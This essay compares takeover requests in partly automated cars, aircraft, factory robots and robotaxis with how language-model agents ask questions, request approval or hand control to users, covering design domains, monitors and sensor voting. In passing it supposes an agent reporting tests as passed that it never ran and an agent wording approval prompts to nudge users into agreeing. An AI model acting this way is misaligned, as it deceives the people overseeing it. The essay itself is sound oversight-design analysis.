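# Takeover requests in automated driving, aviation and robotics, and what they teach about when a language-model agent should hand over to a person

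## What a takeover request is and who is asked

A takeover request is a signal an automated system sends to ask a person to assume control or make a decision. The term comes from research on cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, where the signal is usually a sound and a light in front of the driver. UN rules for cars call it a transition demand. Aircraft, factory robots and driverless taxis have their own versions. More recently, so do language-model agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Designers of vehicles, aircraft and robots have worked on when a machine should continue alone and when it should call a person for much longer than the people who build agents.

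In *Mercedes-Benz’s Drive Pilot L3 Is Super Smooth (but Limited) Hands-Free Driving*, the motoring journalist Perez (2022) described one such request from the driver's point of view. He was in an electric Mercedes on the company's closed proving ground at Immendingen in Germany. Drive Pilot, the Mercedes system for motorway traffic jams, was driving while he played games and read a website on the dashboard screen, which German law permits. Then the car started beeping and red lights flashed around the cockpit, and he had no idea why. A few seconds later a police SUV with its siren on appeared in his mirror. A microphone in the roof had picked up the siren well before he heard it. Once the SUV had sped off, the buttons on the steering wheel lit up green and he could give the driving back to the car.

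The siren meant that the car was about to leave the conditions it could handle, not that anything in it had broken. Engineers design every such system for a set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, places, tasks), called its operational design domain. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International lists tunnels, toll booths, heavy fog, temporary roadworks and emergency vehicles needing to pass among the situations outside Drive Pilot's domain.

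*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers from an automated driving system to a driver and describes the sequence. The system meets a situation it was not designed to handle, issues a takeover request and may begin to slow down. A driver who was watching a film or using a phone stops, looks up, works out what is happening and makes a first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input as a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. The takeover time runs from the request to that input, and the time budget runs from the request to the moment when the system can no longer cope. A handover can be safe only if the time budget is longer than the takeover time.

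Drivers usually put their hands on the wheel before that first deliberate input, but this is weak evidence that they have understood the road. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* reports that for 72% of requests, drivers looked at the instrument cluster before they put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switched the automation off. All the drivers had switched it off within 10 seconds.

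If Perez had ignored the beeping, the prompts would have grown more urgent. If the driver still does not take over, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, places an emergency call and unlocks its doors, according to Mercedes-Benz (2023). A system's fallback is what it does when it cannot go on and no person has taken over.

### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its J3016 standard. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for takeover requests, and they differ mostly in what the person may stop doing.

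At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UNECE approval rule for Level 2 systems, the system assists the driver but never replaces them, so the driver remains responsible. At Level 3 the car monitors the road and the driver may look away, but must be ready to take control back on request. J3016 calls this person the "fallback-ready user". At Level 4, according to BMW Group's *Autonomous Driving*, the driver becomes a passenger and no longer needs to keep an eye on the system. BMW's Level 4 car may still ask the driver to take over when the suitable stretch of road ends, but it must be able to reach a safe stop if nobody does. A Level 3 car will also stop eventually, but Drive Pilot does so in its current lane, as Good Morning America reported, and its designers would much rather the driver took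 over than have the car stop in a motorway lane.

At Level 2, the driver has to detect faults. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems and kept 6,206 in which the driver was simply staying in lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they began to do so before the system disengaged. Many of these drivers stepped in because they had seen something they did not like, not because the system had asked them to. Stepping in often did not end the danger at once. In 78.5% of the 2,031 events where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual driving than in the five seconds before it. Each clip is built around a disengagement,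 so the clips cannot show how often a driver should have stepped in but did not.

The same car may offer both Level 2 and Level 3, so the driver has to know which is active. Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, put 30 people with no Level 3 experience into a Drive Pilot car on a German motorway. Trust went up, but after a spell of Level 3 driving, participants also let go of the wheel under Level 2 until a warning prompted them to take it again. The researchers could not tell whether this was overconfidence or confusion about the mode. Nine people made the opposite mistake and felt they had to keep monitoring the system when it did not require it. The car's messages did not always help, as some drivers who read "Road section unsuitable" could not see what was unsuitable about it.

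Level 3 has struggled commercially. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that Mercedes was shelving Drive Pilot in favour of a Level 2 system. BMWBLOG's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW dropped its own version from the 7 Series because buyers would not pay around €6,000 for a system that worked only up to 60 km/h, when a Level 2 system let them take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. BMW is still developing Level 3, particularly in China. Level 3 remains the best-documented case of a machine that asks an inattentive person for help, but most of the research comes from simulators, test tracks and a small number of cars on the road.

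### Four people who get the call

The driver is an amateur, often alone, who may have been reading e-mail a second earlier. But they are in the car and can see the surroundings that its sensors detect.

Airline pilots are professionals who work in pairs, and both are supposed to monitor the instruments while the autopilot flies. When the autopilot disconnects, a warning sounds and they have control immediately, with no countdown. Altitude usually gives them time to think, but it does not guarantee a good outcome. On Air France flight 447, in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

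Factory robots usually stop before they call a person. A robot arm that meets unexpected resistance, or detects a person inside its fence, halts, and a lamp or a message on the control panel alerts a worker or technician. That person clears the jam and deliberately restarts the arm, normally from outside the fence. The factory loses production while the arm waits, and the physical risk falls on the technician who has to walk up to the machine, so even a needless stop carries some danger.

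Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, rely on remote assistance, in which staff respond to a vehicle's requests for help without necessarily steering it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calls this "fleet response". If a car cannot tell whether cones close a lane, it sends a request and its camera views to a staff member, who advises it while the car keeps driving itself. One person can help many cars this way, but that person has not followed the trip up to that point and sees only what the cameras send.

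Calling all four "human oversight" hides how different the jobs are. The driver and the pilot take over a moving machine, the technician takes over one that has already stopped, and the remote assistant answers a question.

### How language-model agents involve a person

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the screens and controls of 22 agent systems from research papers, commercial products and open-source projects. Several of the patterns they describe are ways to move control between agent and user. From the user's point of view, an agent can involve a person in three ways.

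A language-model agent can ask a person a question while keeping the task. For example, a coding agent that finds two configuration files may ask which one the live system uses. The agent needs a fact or a preference, so its request is close to what a robotaxi asks of remote staff.

An agent can request approval through an approval prompt, in which its software asks the user to permit one action, such as running a command or sending a message. Feng and colleagues note that users of some systems can write their own rules for when the agent must seek approval, and that these rules override settings like the auto-run mode of Cursor, an AI code editor, in which the agent approves its own actions. They also worry that an agent might word its requests to nudge the user towards approving. The beeps that cars use for takeover requests don't quite raise this problem, because they have no wording.

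An agent can hand over the keyboard or browser. In OpenAI's browser agent Operator, the user can take direct control of the web page, for instance to type a password, and then return it. This is the closest equivalent to a driver's takeover. Feng and colleagues raise a question that drivers seldom face, which is whether the agent should abort at once, finish the current step, or undo what it has just done when the user steps in. Some systems also have a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as banks, in which the agent continues only under the user's direct supervision. In driving terms, this moves the user from Level 3 to Level 2 for a few minutes. It has the same weakness as Level 2 because, as Feng and colleagues point out, requiring people to watch does not make them pay attention.

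The three forms also differ in what triggers them. A question normally depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. This is self-diagnosis, a system's judgement of its own state or success, made from its own data and reasoning. An approval prompt often comes from a fixed rule in the software around the model, for example that every command that deletes files needs approval. Such a rule works as an external check, a test whose evidence and verdict do not come from the component or model being judged, and it applies whether or not the model is uncertain. A handover can start either way, or the user can take the mouse, much as Wang and Zhou's drivers braked before anything prompted them.

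### Four outcomes

Any rule for requesting a takeover has four possible outcomes. The road examples below come from Perez's test drive and from an experiment by DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company. The agent examples are illustrations.

| Outcome | Was a person needed? | Did a request come? | On the road | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct request | Yes | Yes | A siren approaches and the car signals the driver to take over | The agent asks before it deletes the only copy of a dataset |
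| Missed fault | Yes | No | The car drifts into the oncoming lane without a warning | The agent reports that tests passed when it never ran them |
| False alarm | No | Yes | A takeover warning comes with no apparent cause | A prompt asks permission to list the files in a folder |
| Correct silence | No | No | A truck cuts in far ahead and the car rightly carries on | The agent corrects a typo as instructed |

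DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment run with the Technical University of Dresden. A safety driver behind a partition steered the car with a joystick, but the 49 participants believed it was driving itself. After several uneventful laps, each person got either a false alarm or a request with a visible reason, a "sensor malfunction" message. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly towards oncoming traffic and the display showed no warning. When the request was clear, people had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average. When the car drifted, nobody took over both safely and in time. Six recovered late, and 40 reacted too late or not at all.

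An earlier experiment by the same partners with 36 people, reported in TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), also found that drivers handled false alarms better than missing warnings. Drivers coped with a false alarm whether or not they had been busy with a tablet. When a needed warning didn't come, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among drivers with the tablet, depending on the situation, and 24% to 61% failed even among those whose only job was to watch.

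Both experiments measured the effect of a single false alarm on a single drive, so they don't show that a system should ask whenever it is in doubt. DEKRA found that after a request, whether or not it was needed, drivers spent about 44% of their time watching the traffic and the controls, up from 35%. A needless request therefore took away some of the freedom that Level 3 is supposed to give.

The burden of false alarms also depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them mistakes, and that a rule stops it at 18 of the mistakes and at 5% of the 980 harmless actions. The user sees 67 prompts, of which 49, nearly three in four, are unnecessary. The two missed mistakes produce no prompt, so they will not appear in a log of requests.

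Approval prompts fit the table less neatly than takeover alerts do. An agent that asks before making a bank transfer is right to ask even if every detail is correct, because the decision belongs to the account holder. For agents, then, the question "was a person needed?" has to cover authority as well as faults.

### What changes when the machine is a coding agent

A car at 60 km/h travels about 85 metres in the 5.1 seconds that DEKRA's drivers needed to get their hands on the wheel, and it has to drive that distance competently for the request to be useful. A coding agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, since the files stay as they are and the user can reply later. In this respect it is more like the robot arm than the car, and much of the engineering meant to give drivers a few more seconds doesn't apply to it.

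Some tasks can't safely be left waiting for a person, though. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. An agent handling a live outage, or a booking that is about to expire, has limited time to wait for an answer. Even when waiting is safe, a user who comes back in the morning to find that the agent stopped after four minutes to ask a trivial question has lost the night's work, and may well switch the questions off.

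Language-model agents also differ from cars in how they fail. Much of the safety hardware in a Level 3 car guards against a part failing. BMWBLOG lists redundant brakes, steering, power supply and control units, and Drive Pilot continuously monitors the performance of its own sensors. A language-model agent seldom fails because a part breaks. It misreads the instruction, works from an outdated file, or assumes a command succeeded when it did not, while all the software runs as written. The closest parallel on the road is DEKRA's drifting car, which showed nothing on its display while the driver was looking elsewhere. A backup sensor protects well against a dead one, but running the same model again may repeat the misreading.

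## Deciding where the system may act alone

A language-model agent that has misread its instructions may not detect the mistake, so its builders can't rely on it to call for help when it should. They can decide in advance where it may work alone and make it call a person when it reaches those limits. Car makers do this with the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. Defining those conditions has turned out to be easier than enabling the car to detect when it has left them.

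### From a list of conditions to a test

A domain's conditions can also include time of day and the required absence of certain road features, according to the SAE definition reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The standards reviewed in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) sort such conditions into scenery (road types and infrastructure), environment (weather and lighting) and dynamic objects (vehicles and pedestrians).

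Whoever defines a domain also has to decide whether it includes conditions that the list leaves out. A restrictive description excludes them, and a permissive one includes them. The choice can differ by attribute. For example, a car's domain could exclude every unlisted road but include every unlisted type of road surface, though whoever wrote it would then have to be very sure that the car can handle any surface.

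Software can check an entry only if the entry has a value to compare with a measurement. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) lists rain under weather, which is itself under environmental conditions, and defines heavy rain as 0.77 centimetres an hour or more. A program can test for that if an instrument on the vehicle measures rainfall in centimetres per hour. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes the usual next step, treating the domain as a space with one dimension for each parameter. While the system runs, a monitor checks whether the current values are still inside the domain.

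Listing the conditions in which a system may act alone works less well for components that learn from examples, such as the neural networks that interpret camera images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies its methods to aircraft that land by camera, points out that engineers mostly use learned models where they can't fully specify the operating conditions. Writing the list requires them to specify those conditions anyway. Limits for the whole vehicle also don't always match the limits of the training data. A clear January afternoon on a motorway may meet every condition on the list and still put the sun at an angle that rarely appears in the training images.

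### The triggers in Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the best worked example of a written domain. It covers automated lane keeping systems, the type of Level 3 system that includes Drive Pilot. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted an increase to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The change took effect in January 2023. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its fallback manoeuvre.

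The manufacturer must base the declared top speed on how far ahead the sensors reliably detect objects, because a faster car needs more distance to stop. Braking at 5 m/s², above which the Regulation counts braking as an emergency manoeuvre, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h, not counting reaction time. The Regulation also defines a lower limit that changes with conditions, the highest speed that the sensors and the weather allow at that moment. In drizzle, a car can therefore slow down to stay within its domain, without calling the driver.

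Seven conditions must hold before the driver can switch the system on:

- the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened;
- the driver is available to take over;
- no failure affects the system's safe operation;
- the data recorder works;
- the weather and the infrastructure allow operation;
- the system has passed its self-check;
- the road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

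If any of these conditions lapses, the system must normally issue a transition demand at once. Two of the seven concern the driver, so they can lapse even on a perfect road if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

Regulation 157 does not fully list the situations that trigger a takeover demand. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation in which the car will call the driver, and include them in the documents that the approval testers assess. The system must also recognise "all situations" in which it needs to hand control back, a much more demanding standard than working through a declared list.

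The Regulation separates planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit on the route. The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. An unplanned event is one that the system could not know about beforehand but that designers should expect, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event.

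French law requires a system to request a takeover when its conditions of use no longer hold, and also when it anticipates that they probably won't hold for the rest of the manoeuvre, according to the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM, 2022). Under this wording, a car that receives a forecast of fog ten kilometres ahead may have to request a takeover before it detects any fog.

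The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) examined the original text of the Regulation to decide whether drivers could safely stop monitoring cars with ALKS. It concluded that the rules require a car to detect when it is outside its domain. The evidence it cites for collision avoidance includes physical tests, but for recognising the edge of the domain it cites an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents and a demonstration drive on real roads. The drive can test only the edges that the car happens to meet that day, so most of the assurance comes from the documents.

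### What the car measures and what it infers

The conditions in a Level 3 domain differ a great deal in how directly a car can check them.

| Condition | What the car measures | What it still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel rotation | Almost nothing |
| Position on an approved road | A satellite fix, matched to a stored map | That the road still looks as it did when someone mapped it |
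| Rain | Drops on the windscreen, and how far the sensors currently reach | Whether the rain exceeds a limit in centimetres per hour |
| Lane markings | Painted lines in the camera image | Which lines are current, and whether a missing line is missing from the road or only from the image |
| Roadworks | Cones, signs, a narrowed lane, sometimes a traffic alert | That these add up to a work zone |

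Speed is easy to check. It is harder to check that the road has a barrier and bans pedestrians, because a satellite fix gives only the vehicle's location and the rest comes from a map. If a contractor removed fifty metres of barrier yesterday, the position reading will be correct, but the system will wrongly conclude that the barrier is still there.

Designers do better to measure the effects of rain than the rain itself. Rain endangers the car mostly by shortening the range of its sensors and lengthening its braking distance. The car can test sensor range. The Regulation gives the example of a self-check confirming that, since the vehicle started, the system has detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer's declared range. Grip is harder to measure until the car brakes.

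Missing lane markings are relatively easy to handle, because the car should call the driver whether the paint has worn off or the camera is dirty. A line that the car sees but should ignore, such as old white paint left beside the temporary yellow lines in a work zone, is more dangerous because a check for missing markings won't detect the problem.

Roadworks involve the most inference, and designers could train another network to recognise them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves learned detectors out of its method because each needs its own training and safety case and, in a strict design process, its own operational design domain. The same reasoning applies well beyond cars. Designers often accept a learned detector anyway because the alternative is no detector, but someone must then check whether that detector is operating within its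 own domain.

At Level 2, the rules leave the driver to recognize conditions that the system may miss. The UN text for driver-assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, states that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". A Level 3 car has to recognize them itself, because its driver may be reading.

### The 2026 rules and the cars on sale

In June 2026 the same UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules in two votes, under two international agreements, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain.

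The new rules go well beyond lane keeping. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft for one of the two agreements, manufacturers must describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. Many of the performance requirements are qualitative, such as the requirement that the system "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter to the driving task. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring of cars in service than on tests with pass marks. That makes sense for a rule meant to cover everything from motorway pilot systems to robotaxis,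 but it gives outsiders fewer numbers to hold a manufacturer to than Regulation 157 does.

The experts also argued about what a system should respond to. Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) requires a system to have some strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road-safety staff. Where a person is ready to take over, that strategy may be a handover.

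None of this has yet replaced Regulation 157. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave participating countries six months to object to the new regulation for type approval, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published the same day as the UN notice, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

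Carmakers offer less Level 3 driving than the rules allow. The UN has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023, but Mercedes had raised Drive Pilot's limit only to 95 km/h on German motorways before it shelved the system, and the system that BMW dropped from the 7 Series was slower still. China's industry ministry granted its first two Level 3 permits in December 2025, one to a Changan model for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other to an Arcfox model for certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Both permits were for trial operation by designated companies, with no sales to private buyers. A European customer looking for a Level 3 car in late 2026 has very little choice.

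### Fences and distances around robots

Factory robots have an older and simpler kind of domain. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, uses the term "safeguarded space" for the area that fences, interlocked gates, light curtains or scanners protect. The robot may run at full speed while the safeguards show that the space is closed, and it stops when someone opens the gate.

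The gate switch gives an excellent signal, but it detects only whether the gate is closed. If a technician walks in and a colleague shuts the gate behind them, the switch will show the gate as closed while a person is inside. This is one reason the restart position outside the fence should have a view of the inside, and why some cells add a floor scanner that detects a person directly.

Where people and robots share space without a fence, the 2025 edition includes a method called speed and separation monitoring, which it took over from an earlier ISO technical specification. Sensors track how far away the person is, and the robot must slow down or stop before the distance falls below a minimum:

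S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's walking speed, which designers take as 1.6 metres per second if they don't measure it, and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the system needs to react, Tₛ is the time the robot needs to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for an arm that reaches in before the sensor registers it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

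If C and Z add up to 0.2 metres, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres needs a minimum distance of 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres. At half the speed, stopping in 0.2 seconds over 0.05 metres, it needs about 0.8 metres. A person standing one metre away is too close to the robot at the higher speed but not at the lower one.

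The robot's minimum distance from people includes a term, Z, for measurement uncertainty. If the scanner locates people less precisely, Z grows and the robot has to keep further away. Few written limits for software agents include a similar allowance for uncertainty.

### Where OpenAI's browser agents hand over

OpenAI's announcement of its browser agent, *Introducing Operator* (January 2025), comes close to defining a domain for an agent. Operator is trained to ask the user to take over when a task needs a login or payment details, or when a site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. During a takeover, Operator does not collect or take screenshots of what the user types. It should also ask for approval before a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an e-mail. Watch mode covers e-mail as well as financial services, and Operator should decline some tasks,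 including bank transactions.

OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and kept much the same limits on what the agent could do alone. The newer agent had to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases. It needed the user's active oversight for certain tasks, such as sending e-mail, and was supposed to refuse high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers.

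Most of these handovers are about the agent's authority and have little to do with its ability. Typing a password is about the easiest thing a browser agent could do, but an agent that never sees the password can't leak it. A car's domain is limited by what the car can do competently, whereas much of the agent's domain is limited by what it is entitled to do.

The situations also vary in how easily software can recognise them. Web pages normally label password boxes in their code, so a plain program could detect one without consulting the model. It could also recognise any bank whose web address is on a list. Recognising a "significant" action is harder because it means judging the consequences, and a button marked "Continue" may open another page or buy a flight. Feng and colleagues write that watch mode must detect sensitive material reliably, but that if it triggers too often, the transfers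 of control break up the user's work.

OpenAI says it trained the model to hand over to the user at logins and to ask for approval. The model therefore has to recognise when it has reached the limit of where it may act alone, although a simple check outside the model could help, at least with logins.

### A domain table for a database agent

Suppose a small online shop lets an agent maintain a test copy of its customer database. The limits below are invented, but a sensible engineer might write each of them.

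| Written limit | What the software can read | What it can't read | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work only on the test copy | The server address and the login | Whether someone has pointed that address at the live database | The login has no rights on the live database, so the command fails |
| Ask before altering any table's structure | The type of each command | What a stored script does once a harmless-looking command starts it | Ask before running |
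| Change at most 500 rows in one step | The row count that the database returns before the change becomes permanent | Rows that disappear from linked tables | Undo and ask |
| Make no changes during the 01:00 backup | The clock | A backup that someone starts by hand | Finish or undo before 01:00 |
| Delete only if a backup is less than a day old | The date on the backup file | Whether the file will actually restore | Ask |
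| Remove no column that another team uses | The last 30 days of logged queries | A report that runs once a year | Ask before starting the task |
| Work only while someone can answer | Whether the person on call has replied within the hour | Whether that person knows this database | Wait |

Now the shop's owner asks the agent to remove duplicate customers. It finds 300, under the limit of 500, and deletes them. The engineer who built the database had set it to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, so 2,100 orders are deleted too. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, reports only the number of rows deleted from the table named in the command. The agent's software therefore counts 300 deletions and raises no request, although the person who set the limit meant it to include the orders.

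Written limits typically fail in this way. This one is easy to fix once someone has noticed the problem, because the software can read from the database's structure which tables have such links. It can then count the rows in all of them or refuse deletions there.

A counter can't fix the column limit, because the yearly report doesn't show up in 30 days of queries and may run from a spreadsheet on someone's laptop that leaves no trace anywhere until the report breaks. The best approach is probably to treat the removal as a planned event in the sense of Regulation 157. The agent knows from the start that the task ends with removing a column, so it can ask the other teams before it moves any data, when the old column will stay intact if nobody replies. If it can't find out whom to ask, the owner should replace the limit with a cruder one that software can check, such as a ban on removing columns.

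## Detecting faults in sensors and software

A written limit gives no protection if the measurement it depends on is wrong. In the database example, the counter worked as its designer intended but showed 300 deleted rows when 2,400 had been deleted. A car's measurements of its speed, its position or the range of its sensors can also be wrong. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 system can switch on only when no failure affects its safe operation, so the car must be able to detect failures. Aircraft designers faced this problem long before car makers, and the checks they developed differ mainly in how much each one relies on the thing it is checking.

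### Broken parts and sound parts that misread

Car makers divide faults between two standards. Ward (2020) explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Regulations* that ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems whose parts work but perform inaccurately, such as a radar or camera that detects an object that isn't there or misses one that is. Ward reports some debate about whether the two are separate, since ISO 21448 was first planned as an addition to ISO 26262. When he wrote, ISO had published only a preliminary version of ISO 21448, which covered systems up to Level 2. ISO published the full standard in 2022.

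A broken part often produces an abnormal signal, such as a drop in voltage, missing data, or a value outside the possible range. A working part can also produce a wrong reading, but its signal looks normal. If a radar registers a steel bridge over the road as a stationary car, every test of the radar's circuits will still pass, so detecting the error takes information from another source.

Some faults do not fit clearly under either standard. A miscalibrated sensor, for example, has intact wiring and responds normally to changes, but all its readings are off by the same amount.

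### Self-tests and plausibility checks

The least independent check is a built-in self-test, in which a component tests its own parts. Airliners measure their airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the airflow and contain a heater to keep ice out. On the Airbus A330, three computers control and monitor the heating of separate sets of probes, according to the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. They should therefore detect a burnt-out heater. But ice crystals can collect in the tube faster than a working heater can melt them. The self-test won't detect this, because it tests the heating and not the airspeed reading.

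A plausibility check compares a reading with what physics allows. The A330's flight control computers switch to a simpler mode if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. An aircraft would have to decelerate at about 1.6 times the acceleration of gravity to slow down that fast, which airliners don't do in cruise. The check needs no second sensor, but it detects only sudden errors. A reading that drifts by one knot a minute will pass the check every second and be wrong by 60 knots after an hour.

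Robot arms use the same idea to detect collisions without any sensor on their surface. The controller calculates the torque, or turning force, that each joint should need for the movement it is making:

τ = M(q)a + C(q, v)v + g(q) + f(v)

Here q, v and a are the positions, speeds and accelerations of the joints. M(q)a is the torque that accelerates the arm, C(q, v)v covers the forces that arise because several joints move at once, g(q) holds the arm up against gravity, and f(v) overcomes friction. The controller compares the result with the torque the motors are producing, which it can estimate from the motor current. The difference, called the residual, should be close to zero. If the arm presses against a person or a jammed part, the residual grows, and when it passes a threshold the arm stops.

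Calculating acceleration from position readings amplifies their noise, so many controllers track the robot arm's momentum, M(q)v, and check whether it changes as the known torques predict.

The threshold is hard to set. Suppose it is 6 newton metres at one joint. A push 0.8 metres from that joint passes it at 7.5 newtons, about the weight of a bag of flour, but a push 0.1 metres away has to reach 60 newtons. A lower threshold would detect gentler contacts, but the arm would also stop more often when nothing has hit it, because cold grease in a gearbox or a box heavier than the operator entered also raises the residual. The method detects a collision only once the arm has touched something, so it can limit an injury but, unlike the distance rule in the ISO robot standard, can't prevent the contact.

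The collision check is only partly independent, because it uses the same position sensors that guide the arm. Some arms add separate torque sensors in the joints.

### Comparing sensors and voting

A system can check two sensors that measure the same quantity against each other. If they disagree by a wide margin, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which from the comparison alone. It can't safely pick one and carry on, but it can stop using both or call a person.

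A system with three sensors can detect a faulty one by comparing it with the other two. The A330 has three independent airspeed systems, each with its own pitot probe. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three values. If one differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and switch to a simpler mode, in which the aircraft loses some automatic protections, including the one that prevents a stall.

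The vote works as long as at least two of the three sensors are sound. Suppose that each sensor has a probability of 0.001 of being faulty at a given moment. If the faults are independent, the probability that two or three are faulty together is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about once in 330,000 such moments. The factor of 3 is there because three different pairs can fail.

If 5% of each sensor's faults instead come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as ice or a shared software error, the probability of such a fault is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The other 95% of faults add about 0.000003 to the probability that the vote fails, for a total of about 0.000053, or once in 19,000 moments. The vote then fails nearly 18 times as often, although each sensor is as reliable as before.

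| Number of sensors | The reading fails if | All faults independent | 5% of faults strike every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the sensor is faulty | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | two or more are faulty | 0.000003 | 0.000053 |
| 5 | three or more are faulty | 0.00000001 | 0.00005 |

Adding two more sensors makes the vote fail 300 times less often if faults are independent, but removes only about a twentieth of the failures if 5% of faults are shared. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure is hard to measure for any particular system because shared faults are rare.

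Redundancy protects only against faults that the sensors don't share. A shared fault can even make the computers reject a working sensor. If ice holds two of three probes at the same false speed, they will outvote the third. Designers try to reduce shared faults by using parts from different makers, separate power supplies and sensors that work on different physical principles. For example, fog that blinds a car's camera affects its radar much less.

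### A monitor that can overrule the main system

The most independent arrangement adds a separate monitor that can stop or override the main system. The monitor can be much simpler than the main system. For example, a program that plans a robot's path has to find a good movement among thousands, while its monitor may only have to cut the motor power if the arm leaves a permitted area or exceeds a permitted speed.

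A monitor is independent only if it has its own evidence. If it uses the same faulty sensor as the main system, it will miss the resulting mistake. It also needs to be reliable, because a false alarm that stops a working system can cause an accident.

### Air France 447

The A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as Air France flight 447 had the three speed systems, the voting and the 30-knot check. Early on 1 June 2009, it was cruising at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board when it met ice crystals, which most likely blocked its pitot probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected.

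Conditions outside the design's assumptions caused all three probes to give wrong readings. The BEA found no malfunction in the heating computers, and the probes met stricter requirements than the certification standards set, but those standards did not represent the conditions that aircraft meet at high altitude. Of the car standards, ISO 21448 fits this failure better than ISO 26262, because the probes were sound but the conditions exceeded their limits.

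The computers found that the speed readings were inconsistent and stopped using them, as their designers intended. They could not work out the true speed, but such icing normally clears within a minute or two. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. The crew only had to keep the aircraft steady, recognise that they had lost their speed readings and, if necessary, fly for a short time by set values of pitch and thrust.

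The crew received no message that the measured speeds disagreed. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and the screen that lists faults showed the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control mode. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to believe that flying too fast was the main danger. The BEA noted that several systems had identified the origin of the problem but produced messages only about the effects on their own functions.

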